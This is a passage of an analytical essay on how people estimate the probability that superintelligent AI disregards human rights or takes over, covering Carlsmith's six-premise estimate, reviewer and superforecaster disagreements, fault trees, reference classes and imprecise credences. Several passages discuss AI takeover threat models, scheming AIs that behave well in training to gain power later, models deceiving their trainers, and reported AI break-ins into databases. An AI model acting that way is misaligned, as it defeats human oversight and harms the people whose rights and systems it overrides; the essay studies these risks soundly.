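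They also disagree about what good behaviour shows, which is far more common than bad behaviour. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations the training data never contained, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained these systems repeatedly until they sounded friendly, so their friendliness is very weak evidence of what they would do with real power. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would apply to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, since the cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone. However, nobody trained the colleague to hand out cookies, and we have long experience of how colleagues turn out, but none of how ASI does.

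Probability theory limits how selectively either side can treat the evidence. If an incident would raise the probability that ASI would be dangerous, a period without one must lower it. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and thinks a serious incident this year is 80% likely if ASI would be dangerous and 40% likely if not. An incident then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a quiet year has a ratio of 20/60, or ⅓, which would lower her estimate to 3.6%. If she had thought incidents very unlikely in both cases, say 2% and 1%, an incident would still have a ratio of 2, but a quiet year would lower her estimate only to 9.9%.

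So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat good behaviour as almost worthless evidence only if they expected visible misbehaviour by present models to be about equally rare under either hypothesis. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that the six cases look just like what their theory predicts. If Barnett and colleagues count friendly behaviour as evidence of safety, they must also count the break-ins as at least slight evidence against it, even though breaking into computers is far from plotting to kill everyone.

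A more basic problem is that all of this evidence comes from systems that could not have taken over if they had tried. MIRI compares testing these systems to judging whether a person would abuse power by watching that person play a board game, knowing they are being watched. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* uses the example of King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how warmly his daughters spoke of him. Two of them turned on him once they had power over him, and he had no safe way to find out beforehand that they would. Bad behaviour in present models may not carry over to a superintelligence either, since it might result from weak training that later developers improve.

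A person can build this doubt into the ratio. Suppose that some piece of misbehaviour would be ten times as likely if an ASI would disregard rights (50% against 5%), provided that the behaviour of present models carries over to ASI. If it doesn't carry over, the misbehaviour is 20% likely in either case. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it carries over gets

likelihood ratio = (0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.20) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.20) = 0.26 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 1.5

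The likelihood ratio of 10 has shrunk to about 1.5, which would raise a person's estimate from 10% to 15%, or from 90% to 93%. If good behaviour were ten times as likely from the forerunners of a respectful ASI, that ratio would shrink in the same way, and seeing the behaviour would lower the estimate from 10% to 7%, or from 90% to 85%.

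## Multiplying the steps of an argument

People can apply a likelihood ratio only to a probability they already have. One way to get a first figure is to list everything that would have to happen before AI took control from humanity, give each step a probability, and multiply. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This rule always holds, even when the steps are not independent, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the individual numbers are sensible, the product will be too, so disputes about the method are mostly about whether people can estimate those numbers sensibly.

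### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Carlsmith estimates the probability that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning, loosely, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilisation. The systems he considers, which he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), need not be superintelligent. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, they make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would affect those plans.

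Each credence in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
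| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives his lowest probabilities, 40% each, to the steps about alignment and disempowerment. He thinks testing would reveal many faults before anyone deployed a system, and that people might regain control even after a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

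For human rights, the 5.4% for disempowerment matters more than the final 5.1%, because permanent disempowerment disregards human rights however good the future is under AI rule. On Carlsmith's numbers, the probability that AI disregards human rights by 2070 is at least 5.4%, since that figure leaves out cases in which AI does great harm but people recover. His figure also takes into account the chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. If they are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong, the remaining four credences multiply to about 10%.

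In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not publish new credences for the premises. Raising only two of them would be enough, since moving alignment difficulty from 40% to 60% and disempowerment from 40% to 55% brings the product to 10.6%.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to review the report and give their own credences. Carlsmith collected the responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Twelve reviewers gave overall figures. The lowest was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was more than 77%, from Soares. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low".

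The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table leaves out one anonymous reviewer, who may have misread the last premise.

| Premise | Lowest reviewer | Highest reviewer | Superforecasters' median |
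|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 0.1% | 95% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 10% | 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 50% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 0.00002% | Over 77% | 1% |

When people multiply their credences, the ratios between their answers matter more than the differences in percentage points. By that measure, the reviewers differed most about alignment difficulty, where Soares's 95% is 950 times Thorstad's 0.1%. Thorstad accounts for much of that gap, since the next lowest answer was 15%. Without him, the reviewers would have differed most about whether failures would do a trillion dollars of damage and whether anyone could build the systems by 2070.

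The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. They thought dangerous systems were more likely than he did, but were far more confident that people would contain them.

The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%, but they disagreed sharply about the individual premises. Wallace gave feasibility by 2070 only a 10% chance, but thought a trillion dollars of damage was 95% likely if the earlier premises held. The engineer put feasibility at 90% and the damage at 10%.

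In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, accepted three of Carlsmith's credences and lowered three others: feasibility from 65% to 25%, disempowerment from 40% to 20%, and catastrophe from 95% to 50%. His total came to about 0.5%. The form he filled in gives Carlsmith's own total as about 0.1% with his low-end credences and about 40% with his high-end ones. Carlsmith writes in his report that even his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

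### How six small disagreements become a large one

Six steps with a probability of about 68% each multiply to 10%, and six at about 98% each multiply to 90%.

| Probability of each of six steps | Product |
|---|---|
| 46% | 1% |
| 61% | 5% |
| 68% | 10% |
| 89% | 50% |
| 98% | 90% |
| 99.8% | 99% |

Two people can accept the same list of steps, disagree moderately about each one, and end up at opposite ends of the published range. Reaching agreement on one step would leave most of the gap. If the person who gives each of the six steps 68% raises one of them to 98%, their total rises only from 10% to about 14%.

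The disagreement is larger than the percentages make it seem, though. Someone who gives a step 98% expects to be wrong about such things one time in fifty, compared with about one time in three for someone who gives it 68%. To reach 90% by multiplying the steps, a person has to be very confident about six separate questions that informed people dispute.

### Steps that depend on one another

The multiplication rule uses the probability of each step given the earlier ones, but people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Carlsmith lists this difficulty among the possible biases in his own estimate. If people treat linked steps as independent, the product is usually too low.

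Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, each of three steps towards a takeover is 90% likely, and if it is easy, each is 10% likely. The probability of all three steps happening is then 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%. Each step has an overall probability of 50%, and a careless forecaster who multiplies these together gets only 12.5%. This is too low because once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the second step is 82% likely. If the second also happens, the third is 89% likely.

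Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagree about one such link, between the failures of different AI systems. Aschenbrenner thinks it implausible that many different systems would all fail in the same way, so he expects some to keep the others in check. Carlsmith replies that the failures would have an obvious common cause, because if nobody has worked out how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

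Steps can also overlap, so a person may count the same doubt twice. Aschenbrenner says that his 20% for disempowerment mostly covers the catastrophic kind. He then gives a 50% chance that the disempowerment would be catastrophic, which halves his total. This isn't pure double counting, because part of his reason for the 50% is that an AI might have better values than people do. But if he had kept Carlsmith's 95% for this last premise, his total would have been about 1% instead of 0.5%.

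### The multiple-stage fallacy

Most people are reluctant to give a very high probability to any disputed claim. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can give at most 53% to a conclusion with six steps, 35% to one with ten and 12% to one with twenty, however good the argument is. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One commenter on the reviews observes that even a ceiling of 99% makes the result too low if the list includes steps nobody doubts, such as the universe not collapsing first. Ten of those steps would lower the final probability by almost 10%.

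Several reviewers seem to have noticed this effect in their own answers. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, was surprised that his credences multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of percent. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's credences multiplied to 44%, but he gave an overall figure of 65%, partly because of this effect.

A survey by Alex Bates for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) gives a rough idea of the size of the bias. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to assume that somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, and to give probabilities for six steps similar to Carlsmith's. The average answers multiply to 18.7%. When he asked them directly for the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, the average was 23.2%. The 14 who considered themselves at least marginally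 expert gave 29.6% by multiplication and 39.1% directly. The direct answers were therefore higher by about a quarter to a third, which is far too small a difference to explain why some people say 1% and others 90%.

Direct answers are not necessarily better. Carlsmith points out that a short argument can obscure how many things have to go wrong, and that a vivid story about an AI takeover may seem more likely than it should because nobody has considered its parts separately. As a check, he reduced his six premises to three, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is just under 5%, close to his original result, but he had already worked at length with the six-premise version and doesn't claim that the check proves much.

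Soares's deeper objection is to the structure of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring every premise to be true, whereas Soares thinks survival requires a long list of things to go right. If survival takes six successes and each is 68% likely, the chance of survival is 10% and the chance of catastrophe is 90%. If the same six numbers were instead the probabilities of steps required for catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be 10%.

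Arithmetic can't show which shape is correct. Carlsmith is surely right that an AI can't take over unless somebody builds it. But once powerful systems exist, avoiding disaster might require developers to align them, every company to use the method that works, and governments to stop anyone who refuses. If failure at any one of these is enough for disaster, Soares's shape fits that part of the problem better. A reasonable model would probably need both shapes.

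### Routes that the chain leaves out

Carlsmith says his product is a lower bound, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, although some of these would count as disregard of human rights.

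Engineers deal with alternative routes by drawing a fault tree. They put the accident they fear at the top and work down to its possible causes. Where several things must all happen, they join them with an AND gate and multiply the conditional probabilities. Where any one of several things is enough, they use an OR gate. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one of them leads to the accident is

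P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ)

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, who study catastrophic risks, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an ASI that had improved itself. Carlsmith's six premises would form a single AND gate in such a tree.

Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to the route Carlsmith analysed, 2% to accidental deployment, and 6% to an ASI that obeys cruel rulers. If the three routes are independent, the total probability is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.94, or about 12.5%. If no two can occur together, it is 13%. If the first two occur only when the third does, it is 6%. In this example, obedience to cruel rulers, which Carlsmith excluded, contributes more than the route he analysed.

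But a fault tree can mislead in the opposite direction to a chain. Someone who thinks of twenty independent routes and is unwilling to give any of them less than 2% will arrive at a total of at least 33%. A pessimist can raise the estimate by thinking of more routes to add to an OR gate, just as a critic can lower it by thinking of more steps to add to an AND gate. Readers are more likely to notice either problem if the person making the estimate explains how they chose the list.

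### Putting a distribution on each step

All these calculations use a single number for each step. Bates wanted to allow for uncertainty about those numbers, so he borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe. For each of his six steps he picked one of the survey answers at random, then multiplied the six to get one possible value for the risk. He repeated this 5,000 times.

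One low answer keeps the result of a run low, because no later answer can exceed 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a final step at 100% would leave that result unchanged. As a result, the risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in about one in twenty.

Three summaries of the same 5,000 results give very different impressions:

- The mean is close to 15%, which was also the estimate of the Future Fund, the charitable fund that held the essay contest Bates had entered.
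- The median is just under 3%.
- The geometric mean, which Bates gives as his headline figure, is about 1.6%. To get it, one multiplies all 5,000 results together and takes the 5,000th root.

The geometric mean is so low because very small values pull it down sharply. The ordinary mean of 20% and 0.02% is about 10%, but their geometric mean is about 0.6%.

The ordinary mean is the right summary for someone who has to bet or make policy, provided they consider each run equally likely to be correct. If someone picks one of 5,000 bags of balls at random and draws a ball from it, the chance that the ball is black is the average share of black balls across the bags, even if half the bags contain hardly any. So Bates's simulation did little to change the 18.7% that comes from multiplying the average answers. Most of the fall to 1.6% is due to the choice of summary.

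Bates warns against putting too much emphasis on the 1.6%. He prefers to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, though he accepts a pessimist's reply that anyone who learned otherwise would have to raise their estimate a great deal. He recommends spending more on finding out which kind of world it is. In his results, one of the most informative questions is whether people could contain a misaligned AI before it disempowered them. That question also accounts for most of the difference between his experts, who on average gave disempowerment 76% at that step, and the whole group, who gave it 57%.

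Mixing answers from different people weakens the method. Someone who thinks alignment is hard probably also expects failures to spread, but a random run may combine one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about the spread of failures. Keeping each person's answers together would probably produce more extreme results in both directions and a somewhat higher mean. The 42 respondents were also already interested in AI risk, and the simulation can't correct for that.

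### One estimate, a year apart

The podcaster Liron Shapira, who puts the chance of doom at roughly 50%, lists eleven claims people make for why it won't happen, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that a misaligned ASI would spare us. Doom happens only if all of them are false. In 2025 a blogger who had debated Shapira on stage gave probabilities to most of the claims and arrived at a 37.5% chance of doom.

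That seemed far too high to him, so he reduced it for three reasons. People have often wrongly predicted the end of the world, superforecasters gave much lower figures, and insiders at AI companies and in government did not seem alarmed. He published an adjusted estimate of 3.38%.

He repeated the exercise just over a year later, and multiplying the steps gave 42.2%. AI had progressed quickly, and systems had broken into other people's databases, which he took as weak evidence that intelligence does not bring moral goodness. But a series of serious, though not catastrophic, incidents had made companies and governments pay attention, so he raised his probability that people would catch a dangerous system in time, from 20% to 30%.

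His published estimate went up much more, from 3.38% to 17.42%. He had decided that two of his three reasons for lowering it were mistaken. He kept the superforecasters but reduced their weight from 80% to 60%, and used their median of 0.88%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The 0.88% was for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, a slightly different event from the one he was estimating. If he had kept the old 37.5% and changed only the adjustments, he would have got 15.5%. So about 12 of the 14 percentage points came from the change of method and about 2 from a year of news about AI. He calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary. With the previous year's weight of 80%, the new steps would have given about 9%.

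## Base rates, ignorance and the range from 10% to 90%

Forecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened and then adjust for the case at hand. To estimate how long a kitchen renovation will take, for example, they can look up how long other kitchen renovations took. Those renovations are the reference class. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that this "outside view" is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than thinking through the details of one's own case. But no superintelligence has ever respected or disregarded anybody's rights, so a forecaster first has to decide which past events are similar enough to count.

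### Counting similar cases

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff makes what he believes is the first attempt to do this for AI more capable than people. He estimates the chance that such an AI would cause human extinction, and the share of the resources now available to people that it would come to control. The table gives his weighted averages for a fifty-year period, with the lowest and highest estimates in brackets.

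| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Species much more intelligent than earlier ones | 6.7% (0% to 67%) | 6% (near 0% to 50%) |
| Threatening or major inventions | 3.9% (0.6% to 6.3%) | 13.7% (1.3% to 17.8%) |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% (near 0% to 58.5%) | – |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% (0% to 0.1%) | 30.5% (34.3% to 69.3%) |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% (0% to 0.06%) | – |
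| Governments and corporations | – | 20% (4.7% to 50%) |

One of these averages, 30.5%, must be a mistake, because it is lower than every estimate that went into it. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and asks readers not to treat it as definitive.

Within each class, he weights the estimates equally unless some are near-duplicates or one seems clearly more relevant. Across the classes, he gives the most weight to intelligent species, then to other extinction threats, and far less to everything else. The result is a prior, which is a starting probability before any adjustment for the details of the case. The prior for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the estimates. The average is about 4% with the arithmetic mean and 0.03% with the geometric mean, which also shrank Bates's estimate. The prior for control of resources is between 5% and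 60%.

Freitas-Groff's range of 5% to 60% mostly measures the share of resources that AI would control, not the chance of an AI takeover. A figure of 20% would mean that AI controls a fifth of what people could otherwise use. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to lie between his extinction range and his resource range. Neither range measures disregard of human rights. An AI that ran 60% of the economy could still obey the law, while one that ran only 5% could violate rights if that share included the prisons. Governments would be a good reference class for rights, since they have a long record of both protecting and violating them, but he uses them only to estimate control of resources.

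The base rate for intelligent species depends heavily on which species are included. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived, so if humans are the only species in the class, the chance that a newly intelligent species wipes out another is 50%. If the class includes all eight species of great ape, the average falls to 6.25%, because as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven have not driven anything extinct. Averaged over about 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%. He also considers invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to an ecosystem without being especially clever. Each predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no effect.

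Inventions raise a different difficulty, because none has ever caused human extinction and a frequency of exactly zero would be overconfident. Freitas-Groff uses a standard correction, which in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

With seven threatening inventions this gives 6.25%, and with eighty it gives 0.6%, close to the two ends of his range. The figures differ only because one person remembers seven inventions that seemed threatening and another remembers eighty from the same historical record.

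### Conquest, and the choice of a class

People who expect the worst often compare an ASI to a colonial power. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, collects such comparisons for thirteen kinds of risk. Pizarro took the Inca Empire with a few hundred men by capturing its emperor during a civil war, after disease had weakened the population. The British East India Company started as a trading firm and acquired an army, courts and the power to tax. The essay suggests that AI systems that people bring in to manage trade or finance could gain power in the same gradual way.

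These cases show that a small group can take over a large society, but not how often this happens, because the essay includes only cases that ended in harm. Estimating the frequency would also require counting the times when the stronger side failed or stopped short of conquest. For example, Siam and Japan kept their independence in the nineteenth century, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896.

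Conquest is still one of the better reference classes for thinking about rights, because conquerors have usually left people alive. After 1066 the Normans took over England's land, law and church offices, but most English people survived. Colonisation was far deadlier for Aboriginal Australians, though they survived as a people. A forecaster who started from conquest would give a high probability that an ASI disregards human rights and a much lower probability that it kills everyone.

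Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. A fifty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to two classes, and smokers and marathon runners have different chances of living to eighty. The usual advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to choose the narrowest class with reliable statistics. An insurer can often do this, but the narrowest class for ASI is empty because none has been built, and the next narrowest might be new technologies, new species or new rulers.

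The reference class problem remains even if the figures are treated as credences. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every interpretation of probability either faces the problem or avoids it by constraining people's probabilities so little, for example by requiring only that they be coherent, that they no longer give any guidance.

Critics say that the method turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps arguing from its favourite class. Freitas-Groff thinks this is informative and doesn't defeat the method, because some classes are more plausible than others, and the exercise at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. In his table, anyone who estimates a high chance of extinction has to rely heavily on what humans did to other animals. That seems a fair defence of the exercise as a check on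 people's reasoning, but it is a weaker defence of the resulting number, because the outside view's reputation comes from things like construction projects and business plans, where people can find many past cases of the same kind.

### Starting from ignorance

Someone who rejects every reference class may fall back on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. If the possibilities are that an ASI respects human rights or disregards them, each gets 50%. If they are that it respects all rights, some rights or none, the chance that it disregards at least some of them is 67%. If they are the possible numbers of survivors, from zero to the world's population of about eight billion, the chance of extinction is about one in eight billion.

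Indifference gives a sensible answer for a die because the six faces are alike, which a person can check by weighing or rolling it. Nobody has found a comparable symmetry between the ways an ASI might behave. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the problem with a factory that makes cubes with edges up to one foot long. If all lengths are equally likely, the next cube has a 50% chance of having an edge under half a foot. If all volumes are equally likely, the chance is 12.5%, because a half-foot cube has an eighth of the volume of a one-foot cube. A person who knows nothing else about the factory has no more reason to choose length than volume.

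Pierre-Simon Laplace applied indifference to the unknown rate at which something happens. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely to begin with, and the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, then the probability that it happens in the next trial is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

People have been farming for about a hundred centuries without going extinct. Laplace's rule therefore puts the probability of extinction in the next century at 1/102, or about 1%. If the count starts with the first *Homo sapiens*, about three thousand centuries ago, the probability is 0.03%.

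One could instead count in years from 1945, when nuclear weapons arrived. Humanity has survived 81 years since then, so under Laplace's rule the probability of surviving ten more is 82/92, and the chance of extinction within a decade is about 11%. This happens to be close to Hubinger's figure, but the calculation uses no information about AI, and using the longer record could give a figure thousands of times lower. Laplace's rule also ignores that nobody would be around to record an extinction, so survivors will always find a perfect record.

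### Counting possible goals

The principle of indifference gives the highest estimates of disregard when it is applied to goals. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, claim that most possible minds would see no value in letting others live in their own way. Suppose, as a simplification, that an ASI's goals have many features, each with two possible outcomes, and that respect for human rights requires ten particular features to turn out right. If every combination is equally likely, the chance of respect is 1 in 1,024 and the chance of disregard is 99.9%.

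But developers do not pick goals at random. If training gets each of the ten features right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of disregard falls to 65%. If it gets each right 99% of the time, the chance is just under 10%. All three calculations have the same number of bad goals and differ only in how strongly training favours the good ones.

*Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by Carlsmith, examines a more careful version of this argument. It considers an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. A great many goals would give an AI a reason to do this, since almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with power, while comparatively few goals are the ones its developers intended. Carlsmith treated the number of goals that lead to scheming only as a reason to take it seriously, without assuming that all goals are equally likely. He put the probability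 of scheming at roughly 25% for capable, goal-directed systems trained with ordinary methods.

In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same kind of argument would prove that neural networks cannot learn. There are vastly more ways to fit a set of training examples and fail on new ones than to fit them and succeed, so anyone who counted would expect a network to fail on almost every new example. In practice networks do well on new examples, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

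This is a strong objection to a raw count, but it doesn't show that training favours respect for human rights. A network that does well on new examples has learned how to behave in cases like the ones it trained on, and a schemer would behave well in those cases too. So defenders of the argument can accept the point about learning and still ask for evidence that training favours sincere goals over others that produce the same behaviour. Belrose and Pope would answer that a count is no evidence of scheming in the first place. They seem right about that, so the useful question is what training does, which researchers can study by experiment. A person who gives 99% because there are so many bad goals has assumed an answer to that question.

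### Leike's range

With starting points this far apart, some people give a range. The best-known is "10% to 90%", which lists of p(doom) values attribute to Jan Leike, who in 2023 co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence. An interviewer gave the range first, in an exchange reproduced in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. He said he had not spent much time pinning down his own p(doom) but guessed that it was "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent". Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too."

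He gave no reasons in that exchange, but he discussed the prospects at length that summer in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He thought his team's plan was "pretty likely going to work". Checking work is often easier than doing it, so people might be able to hand much of alignment research to AI systems and check the results. He had seen no persuasive proof that alignment was impossible, though he had no proof that it was possible either.

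Leike also gave reasons for concern in the interview. He expected a new kind of problem once models understood how they were being trained and could think of good ways to deceive the people training them, so he refused to extrapolate from the good behaviour of models at the time. He also said that somebody else could build an unaligned AI even if OpenAI succeeded. And if every company had an AI that faithfully maximised its shareholders' returns, ordinary people might lose out even though no AI had disobeyed anyone.

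Leike told TIME that "so much is still up in the air" and stressed how much people could still do about it. This suggests he gave a wide range because he thought the outcome was still open. Fast Company's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring 'safety culture'* calls him "even more fatalistic" than Hinton, at 10%, and Bengio, at 20%. This misreads his range, which starts at Hinton's figure and includes Bengio's. Leike has since moved to Anthropic and written that alignment is not solved but increasingly looks solvable, so he might give a lower range today.

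### Four things a range can mean

Someone who says "somewhere between 10% and 90%" may be reporting other people's estimates. If some experts say 10% and others say 90%, a person can describe that range accurately without having a view. Someone who has a view may also adjust it because others disagree. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Hinton as saying in 2024 that his personal estimate was more than 50%. He usually gives 10% to 20%, which allows for the opinions of people who are less worried.

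A range from 10% to 90% may instead describe a single person's belief. Imagine a bag of 100 balls in which ten are certainly black, ten are certainly white, and the colours of the other eighty are unknown. The share of black balls is between 10% and 90%, and the evidence does not favour any figure within that range. Someone whose belief that an ASI would disregard human rights is equally vague has an imprecise probability, which is a set of probabilities instead of one number.

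A range can also be a forecast about one's own opinion. Someone may be at 30% today and think that new evidence could move them to 10% or 90%. They can still have a precise credence, but it must equal the average of the figures they might move to, weighted by the chance of each. If 10% and 90% are the only possible outcomes, they must give a 25% chance to ending up at 90%, because 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. Anyone who expects their figure to rise on average should raise it now. Mood can also change a figure, as Christiano admitted about his own. AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a list of such estimates, asks readers to treat them as glimpses of a person's thinking at one moment.

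The speaker may also not want to defend a number. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, refuses to give one. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes his answer to an interviewer, in which he said he was "not particularly confident" in his figure and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, came closer to refusing than to giving an estimate when he said in 2011, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Leike's answer is probably another example, since he was agreeing with someone who had just said he hadn't thought hard about the number.

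A listener who confuses these meanings can be badly misled. If "10% to 90%" is a report of expert opinion, a survey could correct it. If it is a refusal to estimate, it doesn't indicate how the speaker would act, and the listener would learn more by asking about specific cases. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends stating a separate probability for each way society might respond, and "10% with a treaty and 90% without one" would be more useful to a government than Leike's range.

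### Whether a belief should be a range

Some philosophers think that when evidence is weak, the only reasonable belief is an imprecise one, such as a range of probabilities. Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and another has an unknown bias and has never been tossed. The first coin's record suggests a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, and the principle of indifference gives the second coin the same chance. A single number therefore doesn't distinguish between knowing that a coin is fair and knowing nothing about its bias.

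A precise believer can reply that the difference shows up elsewhere, for example in how much ten heads in a row would change their mind. James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thought this reply exposes the problem with precise probabilities, which is that they require more specific opinions than ignorance of a coin could justify. In *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), he pointed out that someone who treats every bias of the unknown coin as equally likely must give a probability of exactly 17/101 to getting fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses, which is very slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die.

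The statistician Peter Walley had worked out the mathematics in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Ramsey's bettor would buy or sell a ticket at the same price, while Walley's has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price. Someone with a range of 10% to 90% would pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and would sell one for $90 or more. At prices in between, they don't have to do either.

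The philosopher Adam Elga objected that the gap between the prices can lead to foolish choices. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), he considered a person who knows that she is about to be offered two bets on the same claim, one after the other. On the first, she loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. On the second, she wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both would earn her $5 whether or not the claim is true. But if her range is 10% to 90%, the first bet has an expected loss of $7.50 at the top of the range, and the second has the same expected loss at the bottom. If she is allowed to refuse any bet that looks bad somewhere in her range, she can refuse both and give up a certain $5. Defenders answer that she should judge the two bets together, as a plan. Elga thinks that no rule for acting on a range gets this right without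 giving up what made ranges attractive.

A second objection is that learning something can make a person's credence less precise, whatever she learns. In an example from Roger White, a philosopher at MIT, a person has no idea whether a claim is true, so her credence in it is, say, 10% to 90%. A friend who knows the answer takes a coin that she knows is fair and writes "true" on one side and "false" on the other, with the correct word on the heads side. He covers the markings that show which side is heads, then tosses the coin. It lands with "true" facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Her credence in heads, which was exactly 50%, must now match her credence in the claim and spread out to 10% to 90%. The same would have happened if "false" had come up, so she knew beforehand that looking at the coin would make her less precise about the toss. Philosophers call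 this dilation.

Joyce accepted the result. In his view, the person has learned that the coin landed heads if and only if a claim she knows almost nothing about is true, so she ought to be vague about whether it did. That seems reasonable, but a drawback is that gathering evidence can leave a person with less definite beliefs.

Ranges also shrink slowly. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 changes a range of 10% to 90% into one of about 18% to 95%, which is almost as wide. A range of 0% to 100% would never change, so a person who began in complete ignorance could not learn anything. To learn from evidence, a person has to exclude some probabilities at the start, and needs a reason to set the lower limit at 10% rather than 2%.

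When the evidence is this thin, a range still seems an honest way to describe a belief, as long as the person means its ends seriously. A range of 10% to 90% is a stronger claim than it sounds, because anyone who sincerely holds it thinks LeCun's estimate is too low and Yudkowsky's is too high.

### Uncertainty and the burden of proof

People also draw conclusions from the fact that nobody knows. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, that nobody can predict the effects of AI, just as nobody could have predicted those of the printing press. He recommended radical agnosticism, and so considered every specific scenario, including extinction, rather unlikely. He thought people should go ahead with AI.

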